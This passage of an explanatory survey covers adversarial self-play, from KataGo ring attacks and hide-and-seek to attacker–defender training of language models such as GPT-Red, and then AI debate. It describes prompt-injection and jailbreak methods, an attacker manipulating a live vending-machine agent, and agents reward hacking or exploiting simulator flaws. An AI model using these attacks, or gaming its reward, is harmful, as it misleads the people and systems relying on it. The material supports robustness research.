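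The transformer's failure makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause, although Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They think the cause is probably self-play. If both players misjudge rings in the same way, neither is likely to learn that rings can be attacked.

The defences did increase the computation needed for a successful attack. The new attacker from outside the arms race needed less than 5% of the defender's training computation to win 81% of games at 512 visits, but it hardly ever won at 4,096, even after 1,401 days of processor time. The ring attack on the original KataGo, by contrast, had quickly carried over to deeper search. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation compared with finding it. Attackers used 18 times as much computation as defenders during the arms race,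 so faster ways to find attacks would allow many more rounds of training. Robustness in Go is therefore better described by how much computation an attack requires than as simply present or absent.

### The transitive and cyclic parts of a game

An amateur beats the ring adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur. These results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, even though some Go players are plainly better than others. Most games combine such cycles with differences in overall skill, and a simple calculation separates the two.

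Let φ(v, w) be the payoff to strategy v against strategy w, with φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w). Balduzzi and colleagues call a game cyclic if every strategy's payoff averages zero over all opponents. In a game that is not purely cyclic, the average f(v) measures how strong v is in general. The payoff then splits into two parts:

φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + φ_C(v, w)

The bracketed term is the transitive part, the result that a difference in general strength would predict. The remainder, φ_C, is the cyclic part. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proves that this is the only way to split the payoff into a difference in strength and a remainder that averages to zero for every strategy.

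Suppose KataGo always beats the amateur, the amateur always beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo in 97% of games. If a payoff is the share of games won minus the share lost, the adversary's payoff against KataGo is 0.94. KataGo's average payoff, including zero against itself, is (0 + 1 − 0.94)/3 = 0.02, the amateur's is 0, and the adversary's is −0.02. Based on general strength alone, KataGo's payoff against the adversary would be the difference between their averages, 0.04. The real payoff is −0.94, so the cyclic part is −0.98, which makes Go almost purely cyclic among these three players.

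Adding 997 more amateurs raises KataGo's average to 0.997 and makes it look nearly unbeatable, because the average depends on which opponents it includes.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) compares the structure of many games, including chess, Go and the video game StarCraft II, to a spinning top. Height represents general strength, and width represents the variety of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle, where players of similar strength can have very different styles, and narrows towards the best play.

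Wang and colleagues point out that their result conflicts with the idea that Go becomes more transitive as skill rises. If it does, matches involving a program as strong as KataGo should mostly be decided by general strength, but the adversary's matches were not. The two findings are compatible if the pattern applies only to players that are trying to play well. The adversary never learned to play well, so a survey of good players would be unlikely to include anything like it.

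### Leagues and exploiters

Training against one opponent is most likely to fail in the wide part of the top. A learner there can beat its latest opponent by switching to a different style of the same strength, and *A-PSRO* (2023) notes that learners often stall in this way. In population training, a system must do well against opponents with many different styles at once. Switching styles then helps against some opponents and hurts against others, so the reliable way to improve is to become stronger in general.

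AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program from 2019, trained in a population of agents called a league. Its main agents played against themselves and against frozen copies of past players. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in either the current main agents or the league as a whole. An exploiter could succeed with a crude trick that would fail against most opponents. Frozen copies of the exploiters joined the league, so the main agents had to learn to beat these tricks.

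An exploiter plays much the same role as Wang and colleagues' adversary, but during training. Tseng and colleagues' arms race also used such an attacker, but only one at a time, each a retrained copy of the last, which may be why they all used variations on the ring. Wang and colleagues think leagues could be more robust than plain self-play, though they would need more computation. AlphaStar's strength doesn't show that they are, just as KataGo's strength didn't show that it was robust.

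Populations can be useful on a much smaller scale. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (2024) describes a team that first trained three agents with distinct styles of play, then put saved versions of them in a pool of opponents for a new agent. The new agent faced skilled, varied opponents from the start, which past versions of a single agent may never provide. OpenAI likewise trained its attacker GPT‑Red against several defending models.

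### Hide-and-seek

The Go results are mainly about robustness. The best-known evidence on escalation in games comes from a hide-and-seek experiment in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019). One to three hiders and one to three seekers shared a simulated space with walls, ramps and movable boxes. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The hiders scored 1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers scored the opposite. Seekers could not move for the first 40% of each round, giving the hiders time to prepare. Neither team was rewarded for using objects.

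The teams went through six stages:

| Stage | Approximate start, in rounds played | New behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Chasing | Early training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 2. Forts | 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| 3. Ramps | 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| 4. Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
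| 5. Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| 6. Surf defence | Later still | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. They had not intended box surfing, which was possible because an agent could push itself along whether or not it was on the ground, and a box it was gripping moved with it. Agents also exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics, and some hiders ran out of the play area behind a shield of boxes.

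This is an arms race, since each team developed new behaviours in response to the other's, and it produced skills that no one had planned. Competition also mattered. Baker and colleagues trained other agents to seek out unfamiliar situations instead of competing, and these agents moved the boxes far less when given the same full observations.

The hide-and-seek experiment is weaker evidence of general capability, because much of what the agents learned was tied to the original game. Baker and colleagues retrained them on five new tasks and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents trained for curiosity. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks, two of which involved memory and navigation. On a task that required building a shelter around an object, they learned slightly more slowly than the agents that started from scratch, even though they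 had practised building shelters over hundreds of millions of rounds.

Baker and colleagues think the environment is unlikely to produce a seventh stage of the race, and fewer stages appeared when they varied the layout less.

*Co-Evolving Complexity* (Hill, 2025) reports a cleaner test of what a learning opponent adds. An attacker designed units and sent them down a board towards four defenders. After 500 games in which both sides learned, the attacker threatened both flanks at once in 94% of games and placed a sturdy unit in front of a damaging one in 98%. For an attacker trained against defenders that moved at random, the figures were only 14% and 21%. But those games lasted 14 steps on average, compared with 83 when both sides learned, so there was less time for tactics and less need for them. The comparison shows that good opposition matters, but not that the opponent has to keep learning,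 because a skilled but fixed defender might have had a similar effect.

### Self-play drivers

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, report a much more favourable result for robustness. Their simulator, Gigaflow, put up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians on the same roads, all controlled by one neural network. The network trained without any human driving data and drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days.

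Each agent had its own destination and was rewarded for getting there, avoiding collisions, keeping to its lane and obeying traffic signals. The simulator weighted these rewards at random for each agent, so some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic. No agent could see another's goals or reward weights, so each had to cope with drivers it could not predict.

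The network beat specialised systems on three external driving benchmarks without training on any of them. On the one based on Waymo's recordings of real traffic, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of these to be both avoidable and the network's fault. They also report an average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents, but in that test every vehicle had settings that put safety first.

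This setting was only slightly adversarial. Two drivers may compete for the same gap in traffic, but a collision is normally bad for both, and no driver was rewarded for making another crash. The benchmark traffic followed rules or recorded paths, so unlike KataGo and Gleave and colleagues' robots, the network did not face an attacker trained to find its weaknesses. The result is strong evidence of robustness to varied traffic, but it does not show how the network would fare against a driver trained to cause accidents.

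The variety of training seems to have mattered as much as the amount. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained AI drivers by self-play for up to 100 billion steps and found that scale alone did not prepare them for traffic that followed different rules. It credits Gigaflow's randomised rewards with solving this problem. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the rate of at-fault collisions in rule-based traffic fell from 42.8% with ten training maps to 3.8% with 50,000.

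Good self-play drivers may still be hard for people to share the road with. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that they can drift away from human habits and become unpredictable. A little human data helps when maps are scarce. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving cut the at-fault rate from 28.9% to 16.8%. Yin (2026), in *Pictura*, mentions a more adversarial method in which a "teacher" proposes hard but solvable scenarios, which improves driving in rare situations.

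Gigaflow's result has also proved hard to repeat. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained smaller networks with less simulated driving, on a map of the Estonian city of Tartu. Their two networks scored 29 and 30 on a benchmark where Gigaflow scored 93. Some cars learned to avoid the penalty for running a red light by swerving into the oncoming lane, where the simulator had no stop line.

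That trick resembles box surfing, but it did not help the car defeat anyone. An agent trained by reinforcement learning will exploit a flaw in its simulator whenever doing so increases its reward. Competition can make more flaws useful to exploit, as it did when the hiders locked away the ramps, but agents also exploit flaws without it.

### What games can show

Robustness is easier to achieve in games than in most real settings, because the rules limit what an attacker can do and each game has a clear winner. A Go program, like a Core War warrior, also has no other task that a stronger defence might impair. KataGo's weakness is therefore strong evidence that skill and self-play do not guarantee robustness. It is less certain how common such weaknesses are in other systems, and Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

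Being able to restart games easily helped the attackers as well as the defenders. Wang and colleagues' adversary could lose game after game to a frozen copy of KataGo and keep playing, limited only by computation. Someone attacking a commercial service might face usage limits or a defender that adapts to the attack, and Tseng and colleagues suggest adaptive defences. But these obstacles matter less if the attacker can first practise on a similar public system. The ring attack also worked against other Go programs, at low rates when the automated adversary used it and much more reliably when used by human players who understood it.

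Fixed rules also limit escalation. The hide-and-seek agents ran out of new strategies because they had only a few kinds of object to use, while an attacker with access to real software has far more to work with. However, the agents needed hundreds of millions of rounds to discover box surfing, and few real contests allow that many failures.

Games are weakest as evidence about whether competition produces harmful traits. KataGo's adversary won by setting traps, which are as normal in Go as bluffing is in poker. The adversary can only play Go, so its success does not indicate whether a more general system trained the same way would mislead people outside the game.

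## Training attacking and defending language models together

Unlike Go programs, language models work in many settings, so skills they gain from competing may matter outside the competition. Developers worry about two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make the model produce something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides hostile instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that the model reads while doing a task. One response is adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks designed to defeat it. The method began with image classifiers.

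### Image classifiers

By 2014 researchers had found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues proposed training the classifier against the worst such change. Their objective was

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, θ is the classifier's weights and L is its loss. At each training step, the program searches for a change that makes the loss large, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image. The attacker is a search procedure that starts afresh on every image, so it does not improve during training.

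Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that training image classifiers on attacks prepared in advance gave little protection against new ones. Only attacks generated during training produced meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of attack used.

Madry's objective is zero-sum, since the attacker raises the same loss that the classifier lowers. In 2023 Alexander Robey and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this is a mistake. The classifier is judged by how many labels it gets wrong, but that count gives no gradient to follow, so training uses a smooth loss that is an upper bound on the error. Lowering this bound helps the defender, but raising it does not necessarily help the attacker, because the error itself may not change.

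Suppose an image classifier chooses among three labels, and an attacker can change the image in one of two ways. The first change gives the correct label a probability of 40% and the other two 30% each. The classifier is still right, and its loss is −ln 0.40 ≈ 0.92. The second change gives the correct label 45% and a wrong one 55%. The classifier is now wrong, but its loss is only −ln 0.45 ≈ 0.80. An attacker that maximises the loss picks the first change and fails. Robey and colleagues' attacker instead tries to raise a wrong label's probability above the correct label's, while the defender still minimises the usual loss. The two goals are no longer exact opposites, and the defender trains against attacks that cause errors.

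### Why fixed defences fail

Nasr and colleagues found that researchers working on language models had largely forgotten a lesson from work on images, that a defence should be tested with attacks designed to beat it. Developers usually tested their defences with a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack. Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each of 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Every attack repeated the same loop of proposing a prompt, trying it, scoring the result and revising the prompt. Depending on the defence, the revisions were made by a gradient method, a model trained by reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search or a person.

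| Type of defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Adds instructions that remind the model of its real task | Above 95% against all three tested |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of past attacks | 96% to 100% against all three tested |
| Filtering | Uses a second model to block suspicious text | Above 90% against three, 71% against a fourth |
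| Hidden checks | Runs a secret test to see whether the input has misled the model | 95% against one, and a complete bypass of the other |

Each rate is the share of test cases in which the attack reached its goal. The test cases differ between defences, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. They do show how misleading fixed tests can be, since one of the trained defences let through 2% of attacks on a standard test and 96% of adaptive ones.

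The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computation because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computation it would take. Their results therefore don't rule out a defence that makes attacks require a lot of computation, as the best defences for KataGo did. Other work supports the general finding, though. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%.

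In Nasr and colleagues' study, people were still the best attackers. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 entrants in a contest collectively succeeded every time. A developer who wanted to train a model against strong attacks therefore had no automated attacker good enough to generate them.

### How GPT-Red trains

OpenAI set out to build one. In OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company described using reinforcement learning to train an attacker that looked for weaknesses in its browser agent. GPT-Red, from July 2026, applies the idea on a much larger scale and to many more kinds of task. Each round of training has six steps:

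1. The program picks an ordinary task, a defending model to carry it out, and a place where an attack can go, such as one search result or one email.
2. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as making the defender leak private data, along with limited information about the task.
3. GPT-Red tries attacks on the defender, sees how it responds, and revises them. These practice attempts do not count.
4. GPT-Red submits a final attack. Automatic checks reject any that break the rules, for example by altering something a real attacker could not reach, and a rejected attack earns nothing.
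5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues with its task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

OpenAI usually gives the two sides rewards that are not exact opposites. GPT-Red earns its reward if a valid attack achieves its goal. The defender earns its reward only if it resists the attack and also finishes the original task, which discourages it from staying safe by doing nothing. If the defender ignores the hostile text but fails the original task, neither side earns its reward. Jailbreak tasks are closer to zero-sum. A single score measures how harmful the defender's answer is, and the attacker tries to raise it while the defender tries to lower it.

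GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, and the models defending against it included GPT-5.5 and earlier models. OpenAI used about as much computation as it uses for a production model's reinforcement learning, and calls this the largest documented training run devoted to language model safety.

### Does the contest make progress?

In a smaller experiment on direct prompt injections, where a message tries to override higher-priority instructions, OpenAI compared three attackers. The first was a frozen model that wrote attacks when prompted. The second was a frozen model that could also test its attacks on the defender before submitting one. The third learned alongside the defender. Defenders trained against the learning attacker became robust fastest and were the most robust on held-out tests. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of competition, because defenders facing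 the frozen attackers got adversarial practice without an opponent that learned.

During the run, the attacker's success rate repeatedly dipped as the defender learned to block one approach, then recovered as the attacker found another. To test whether the attacker was only cycling through the same approaches, OpenAI matched saved versions of it with earlier and later versions of the defender, much as Nolfi and Floreano did with their robots. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. The attacker was therefore adding to its skills, at least against opponents from its own run.

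Training against a defender that learned also made OpenAI's attackers better at beating unfamiliar defenders. Attackers trained against a fixed defender became good at beating it but did worse against others. This is real escalation, because the attackers' gains extended beyond the contest they trained in.

In early experiments with a single responsive defender, however, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as a GAN's generator can settle on a few kinds of image. OpenAI therefore trained the attacker against many defenders, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack. No single trick works on all of them, so the attacker has to probe each one for its weaknesses. When OpenAI tested GPT-Red on nine frozen defenders, attacks it had developed for one often failed against the others, which shows that it had learned to tailor its approach. The league that trained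 AlphaStar relied on a similar variety of opponents.

### GPT-Red against people and live systems

OpenAI tested the finished attacker, GPT-Red, on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, which were not part of its training. It found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

Training explains only part of this gap. OpenAI found that an ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers when it wrote a single attack without trying it out, and much better when it could first practise on the defender. GPT-Red was better still, and made more use of the chance to practise. OpenAI adds that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. OpenAI's results are nearly the reverse of Nasr and colleagues' finding that people outdid automated search. But the human score in Nasr and colleagues' study combined the efforts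 of a large group, and the automated attackers in that study had far less training than GPT-Red.

GPT-Red also succeeded against a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, setting prices and ordering stock. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, giving both the same tools, on ten other tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. The two did about equally well on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

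### The effect on GPT-5.6

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to write attacks for the training of GPT-5.6, so the attacker did not keep learning alongside the production model. The back-and-forth between attacker and defender happens from one release to the next, since OpenAI had trained several earlier models against weaker versions of GPT-Red.

OpenAI reports the results with several different denominators:

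| Test of GPT-5.6 | What the percentage counts | Attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | Individual attacks | 0.05% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red on the competition scenarios | Individual attempts | Below 4% |
| Strong attacks and types of task kept out of training | Held-out attacks | From 11% to just under 50%, depending on the test |
| Recorded human attacks from the 2025 competition | Individual attacks | None |

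The third row reports the hardest and most informative test. In one part, OpenAI sorted GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out whole categories of work from training, including coding by AI agents. GPT-5.6 improved a great deal on attacks it had not seen, but on some of these tests an attacker would still succeed in a large minority of cases. The apparently perfect result in the last row is weaker evidence because people wrote those attacks for older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

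The 84% for GPT-5.1 is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found at least one working attack, while the figure below 4% for GPT-5.6 is an average over attempts, so the two are not directly comparable. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have about an 87% chance (1 − 0.96⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much easier than others, but a low success rate per attempt still offers limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

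Some comparisons between models use the same measure. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that imitates the defender's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI also reports that the extra training left general abilities intact and did not make the model refuse legitimate requests, so the model did not become more resistant simply by doing less.

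Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which built the attacker, trained the defender and designed most of the tests. The fairest outside comparison is with other developers' models. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 with reinforcement learning to resist injections and reports that about 1% of attacks succeeded when the model used a browser and an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment. Anthropic still considers that a meaningful risk. A public challenge described by the software developer Willison (2026) is an independent sign of progress. People made about 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by email from an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, and all failed. Willison thinks the labs' training makes such attacks much harder. But the assistant also had explicit instructions not to reveal secrets, and members of the public sending emails are a weaker test than an attacker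 trained for the purpose.

### Three smaller experiments

Outside researchers cannot repeat OpenAI's experiment at full size, but several teams have tried the approach on small models whose weights are public. The teams disagree about how the contest should work.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, which uses one model as both attacker and defender. The model rewrites a request as an attack, then has to answer it, reasoning privately in each role before acting. The core of the game is zero-sum, so in theory every prompt gets an answer that the judge considers safe once the game reaches equilibrium. Suppose the judge scores each answer from −1 to 1, and a plain refusal scores 0. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least 0. If any prompt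 led to a negative score, the attacker could switch to that prompt and bring the average below 0, so no such prompt can exist at equilibrium.

The guarantee holds only if the judge is right and training reaches an equilibrium, which practical training may never do. A defender that refuses everything would also satisfy the guarantee, so Liu and colleagues include harmless requests, on which the attacker wins by provoking a refusal.

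*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) presents AdvGame, which uses separate attacker and defender models and rejects the zero-sum form. If the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, it can win by confusing the defender into writing gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. The defender then learns little about real attacks. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker only when the defender helps with a harmful request or declines a harmless one. Robey and colleagues had corrected a similar problem in image classifiers, where the attacker's nominal goal was also a poor guide to the failures that mattered.

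*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, Microsoft's version, which also uses two models but updates them in turns, ten steps at a time. It trains the attacker alone first to prevent disengagement, because when both models start from scratch, the defender soon wins nearly every contest.

All three teams trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives percentages before and after training, with an attacker of the same size in each case. HarmBench, WildJailbreak and DAN are public collections of jailbreaks and harmful requests. XSTest contains harmless requests that look dangerous, such as asking how to kill a process on a computer.

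| Measure | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | AdvGRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench attacks that succeed | 31.6 → 16.8 | 31.6 → 4.7 | 18.8 → 8.1 |
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | 69.6 → 41.1 | 69.6 → 8.5 | 85.9 → 31.7 |
| DAN attacks that succeed | 36.3 → 36.3 | 36.3 → 10.3 | 39.3 → 25.7 |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 100 → 98.4 | 100 → 94.4 | 99.2 → 95.6 |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 82.4 → 82.8 | 82.4 → 81.2 | 95.6 → 95.6 |
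| Score for following instructions | 29.4 → 25.9 | 29.4 → 30.7 | 31.3 → 29.7 |

The first two columns come from Paulus and colleagues' tests and the third from Bullwinkel and colleagues', which is why the same model has different starting scores. Changes within a column are more reliable than differences between columns. But even changes within a column depend on who ran the test, since Liu and colleagues found in their own evaluation that Self-RedTeam cut the success rate of DAN attacks from 39.0% to 22.2%.

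All three methods made the model safer on most tests, and it refused only slightly more harmless requests. But when Paulus and colleagues applied AdvGame to Llama 3.1, another open model, the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests it answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. Training against a stronger attacker can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. In AdvGRPO, replacing the attacker with one twice as large reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 31.7% to 21.2%, but it also reduced the share of harmless requests answered from 95.6% to 88.8%.

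Training models this way can worsen ordinary conversation as well as increase refusals. Self-play alone cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 74.2% to 27.2%, but the share of the model's answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4o's also fell, from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues restored that share to 38.1% by mixing in training on ordinary conversations, but the attack success rate then rose to 37.2%.

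Paulus and colleagues also tested their finished Qwen defender against attacks that adapt to their target. Two methods that write readable prompts succeeded on 7% and 10% of harmful requests, down from 45% and 49% before training. A third, which uses the model's weights to find unreadable strings of text, succeeded on 25%, down from 62%. AdvGame's own attacker writes only readable text, and the defender's robustness extended better to new attacks of that kind than to the unreadable strings. Nasr and colleagues describe a similar pattern for images.

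### How much the learning attacker adds

Self-RedTeam and AdvGame both have controls that separate the effect of a learning attacker from the effect of more safety training. For Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues trained one version of the 14-billion-parameter model against fixed attacks and another by self-play, and gave both the extra training on conversations. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell to 50.5% with fixed attacks and 37.2% with self-play. The rates for DAN attacks were nearly the same, at 10.4% and 10.6%. Averaged over the benchmarks, self-play was about 17% better in relative terms, but training took 44% to 48% longer before the extra conversation training.

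Paulus and colleagues found similar results. With an attacker that learned only to format its output correctly, attacks on the defender succeeded 5.1% of the time on HarmBench, 16.6% on WildJailbreak and 15.0% on DAN. With an attacker that kept learning to attack, the rates were 4.7%, 8.5% and 10.3%.

These gains are real, but other design choices mattered more. When the AdvGame judge scored answers one at a time instead of comparing them in pairs, successful WildJailbreak attacks rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. When the researchers generated training examples with the latest versions of the models instead of running averages of recent versions, the figure rose to 49.5%. A single score is easier for a model to exploit, and averaging keeps each model from adapting too strongly to its opponent's latest change. AdvGame's lead over Self-RedTeam is therefore poor evidence on whether a contest should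 be zero-sum, because the two differ in many other ways. AdvGRPO, whose two models push one shared score in opposite directions, still improved safety considerably.

### Narrow attackers

The teams also differ on whether a defender that learns keeps the attacks varied. Liu and colleagues sorted attacks into 35 tactics. An attacker that faced a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. Under self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%, and the effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6, because a trick stops working once the defender has learned to block it.

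In AdvGRPO, however, the defender learned too, and the attacker still settled on a few ways to frame its requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute this to their training algorithm, GRPO, which tends to reduce the variety of a model's output. They tried two published remedies that encourage varied wording, but neither restored variety of strategy. They suspect this lack of variety is why the defender improved less on DAN, whose jailbreaks differ in style from those it had trained against. They suggest rewarding new strategies directly or training the attacker against a pool of defenders.

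Together with OpenAI's experience of a single defender, this means that a responsive opponent helps keep attacks varied but does not guarantee variety. Similarly, in the Avida experiments, mutual adaptation increased complexity only when many lineages coexisted.

### Long exchanges and images

Most of this training uses single-message text attacks. Longer conversations give an attacker more chances to adapt. Against GPT-4.1, the larger of Bullwinkel and colleagues' two attacker models succeeded on about 79% of harmful goals with a single message and on 90% to 91% with up to five messages. They trained their published defenders only against single-message attacks.

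Liu and colleagues tested their defenders with an agent that plans an attack over several turns. Before training, the agent succeeded 76% to 88% of the time, depending on the size of the model. After training, it still succeeded 62% to 80% of the time, although the same defenders had improved much more against some single-message attacks. Tests that end too early can hide this weakness. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, reports success rates of just 0% to 1% across a benchmark of 21 scenarios when only the attacker's first turn is counted.

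GPT-Red can hide instructions in pictures, including realistic documents and web advertisements, and OpenAI included such attacks in training. But OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on images, long exchanges and jailbreaks than on written prompt injections. GPT-5.6's strongest results are for written injections, so they provide little evidence of how it would fare against an attacker equally well trained in the other three areas.

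### The attacker as a by-product

Every successful run of this kind produces an attacker as well as a defender. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company and separate from its products, so that users cannot use its attacking skills. Self-RedTeam uses one set of weights for both roles, so anyone who has the defender also has the attacker. Paulus and colleagues object that a model which will write harmful attacks when given the right prompt cannot be a safe defender.

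The attacker's skill comes from training, not merely from a willingness to cause harm. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested several models whose safety training had been removed, these achieved only about 11% to 55% of harmful goals against GPT-4.1. Their own trained attacker achieved 90% to 91%. Before attack training, the same model achieved about 60% with the same instructions and several turns, so it already had some of that skill. Once trained, it also achieved 82% to 93% of goals against three other models it had never faced.

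Such an attacker is cheap to make. Paulus and colleagues used 16 graphics processors for at most 48 hours per run, or 768 processor-hours. If each processor rents for an assumed $3 an hour, a run costs up to about $2,300, not counting the trial runs needed to find good settings. Their code is public. Given ten attempts at each harmful request, the resulting attacker succeeded on 56% of requests against the original Qwen model, but on only 11% against the defender it had trained with.

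Copying GPT-Red would cost far more than copying a small attacker, which anyone with a modest budget can reproduce. It would take a frontier model to start from and a training run on the scale of a major release. OpenAI's secrecy is therefore more useful for GPT-Red than it would be for a small attacker, but it only delays others. Any developer with a comparable model can train a comparable attacker, and the published description gives them a good idea of how to do it.

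According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic announced Anvil on 13 November 2026, an automated system built on Claude that looks for ways around the safeguards of AI models. In tests of biosecurity safeguards, Anvil found more serious jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 combinations and tied in the other. In cybersecurity, it broke through in all 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours each time. It needed 435 requests to find a first substantial leak of a model's private reasoning, compared with about 102,200 for human experts. These results show progress in automated attacks, but they don't measure whether training against Anvil makes a model more robust.

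Secrecy also hinders defence. Outsiders cannot use GPT-Red to check OpenAI's figures, and smaller developers cannot use it to test their own products. Nasr and colleagues published their methods because, they argue, developers without strong tests will keep releasing defences that only appear to work. Paulus and colleagues released their code but recommend keeping trained attackers and collections of successful attacks in controlled settings. A developer could keep the weights of its strongest attackers private and still let outside testers run those attackers against other companies' models.

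If other groups train attackers like GPT-Red, the models most at risk are those that never trained against one. GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced up to GPT-5.5, and people will keep using older and cheaper models after better-defended ones appear. GPT-5.6 is better defended, but it trained against only one family of attackers. In the nine-round arms race, KataGo also trained against a single series of attackers, and an attacker from outside that series could still beat it when KataGo searched only briefly. A similar test for GPT-5.6 would use an attacker trained separately by another laboratory.

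OpenAI expects the contest to continue, with each more robust model giving the next attacker a harder opponent to train against, and each stronger attacker making the next model more robust. This deliberate escalation favours defence as long as the strongest attacking models belong to developers who use them to fix their own models before someone else finds the same flaws.

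## Rival models as checks on one another

Contests between attackers and defenders can make the defender stronger, and a contest between two models can also help a judge who knows less than either of them. If both models are trying to convince the judge, each has a reason to point out the other's errors, including ones the judge would have missed. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems this way on questions too hard for people to check directly.

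"AI Safety via Debate" describes a game in which two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge picks the model that said the most useful true things. Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One model answers Alaska and the other answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to weigh the last unanswered point, even if they knew nothing about passports at the start.

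The game is zero-sum, and the models learn it by self-play. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, training models to win also trains them to be honest, but otherwise it trains them to lie skillfully.

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only a few pixels. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of digits. When the two programs took turns choosing the six pixels, the program arguing for the right digit won 88.9% of the time. In those games, its opponent had to name a wrong digit in advance. When the opponent could change its answer during the game, the program arguing for the right digit won only 74.4% of the time.

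### Training with a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a much more capable model. During training, developers often use one language model as a judge to score another's answers. The model being trained then tends to learn reward hacking, which here means producing answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

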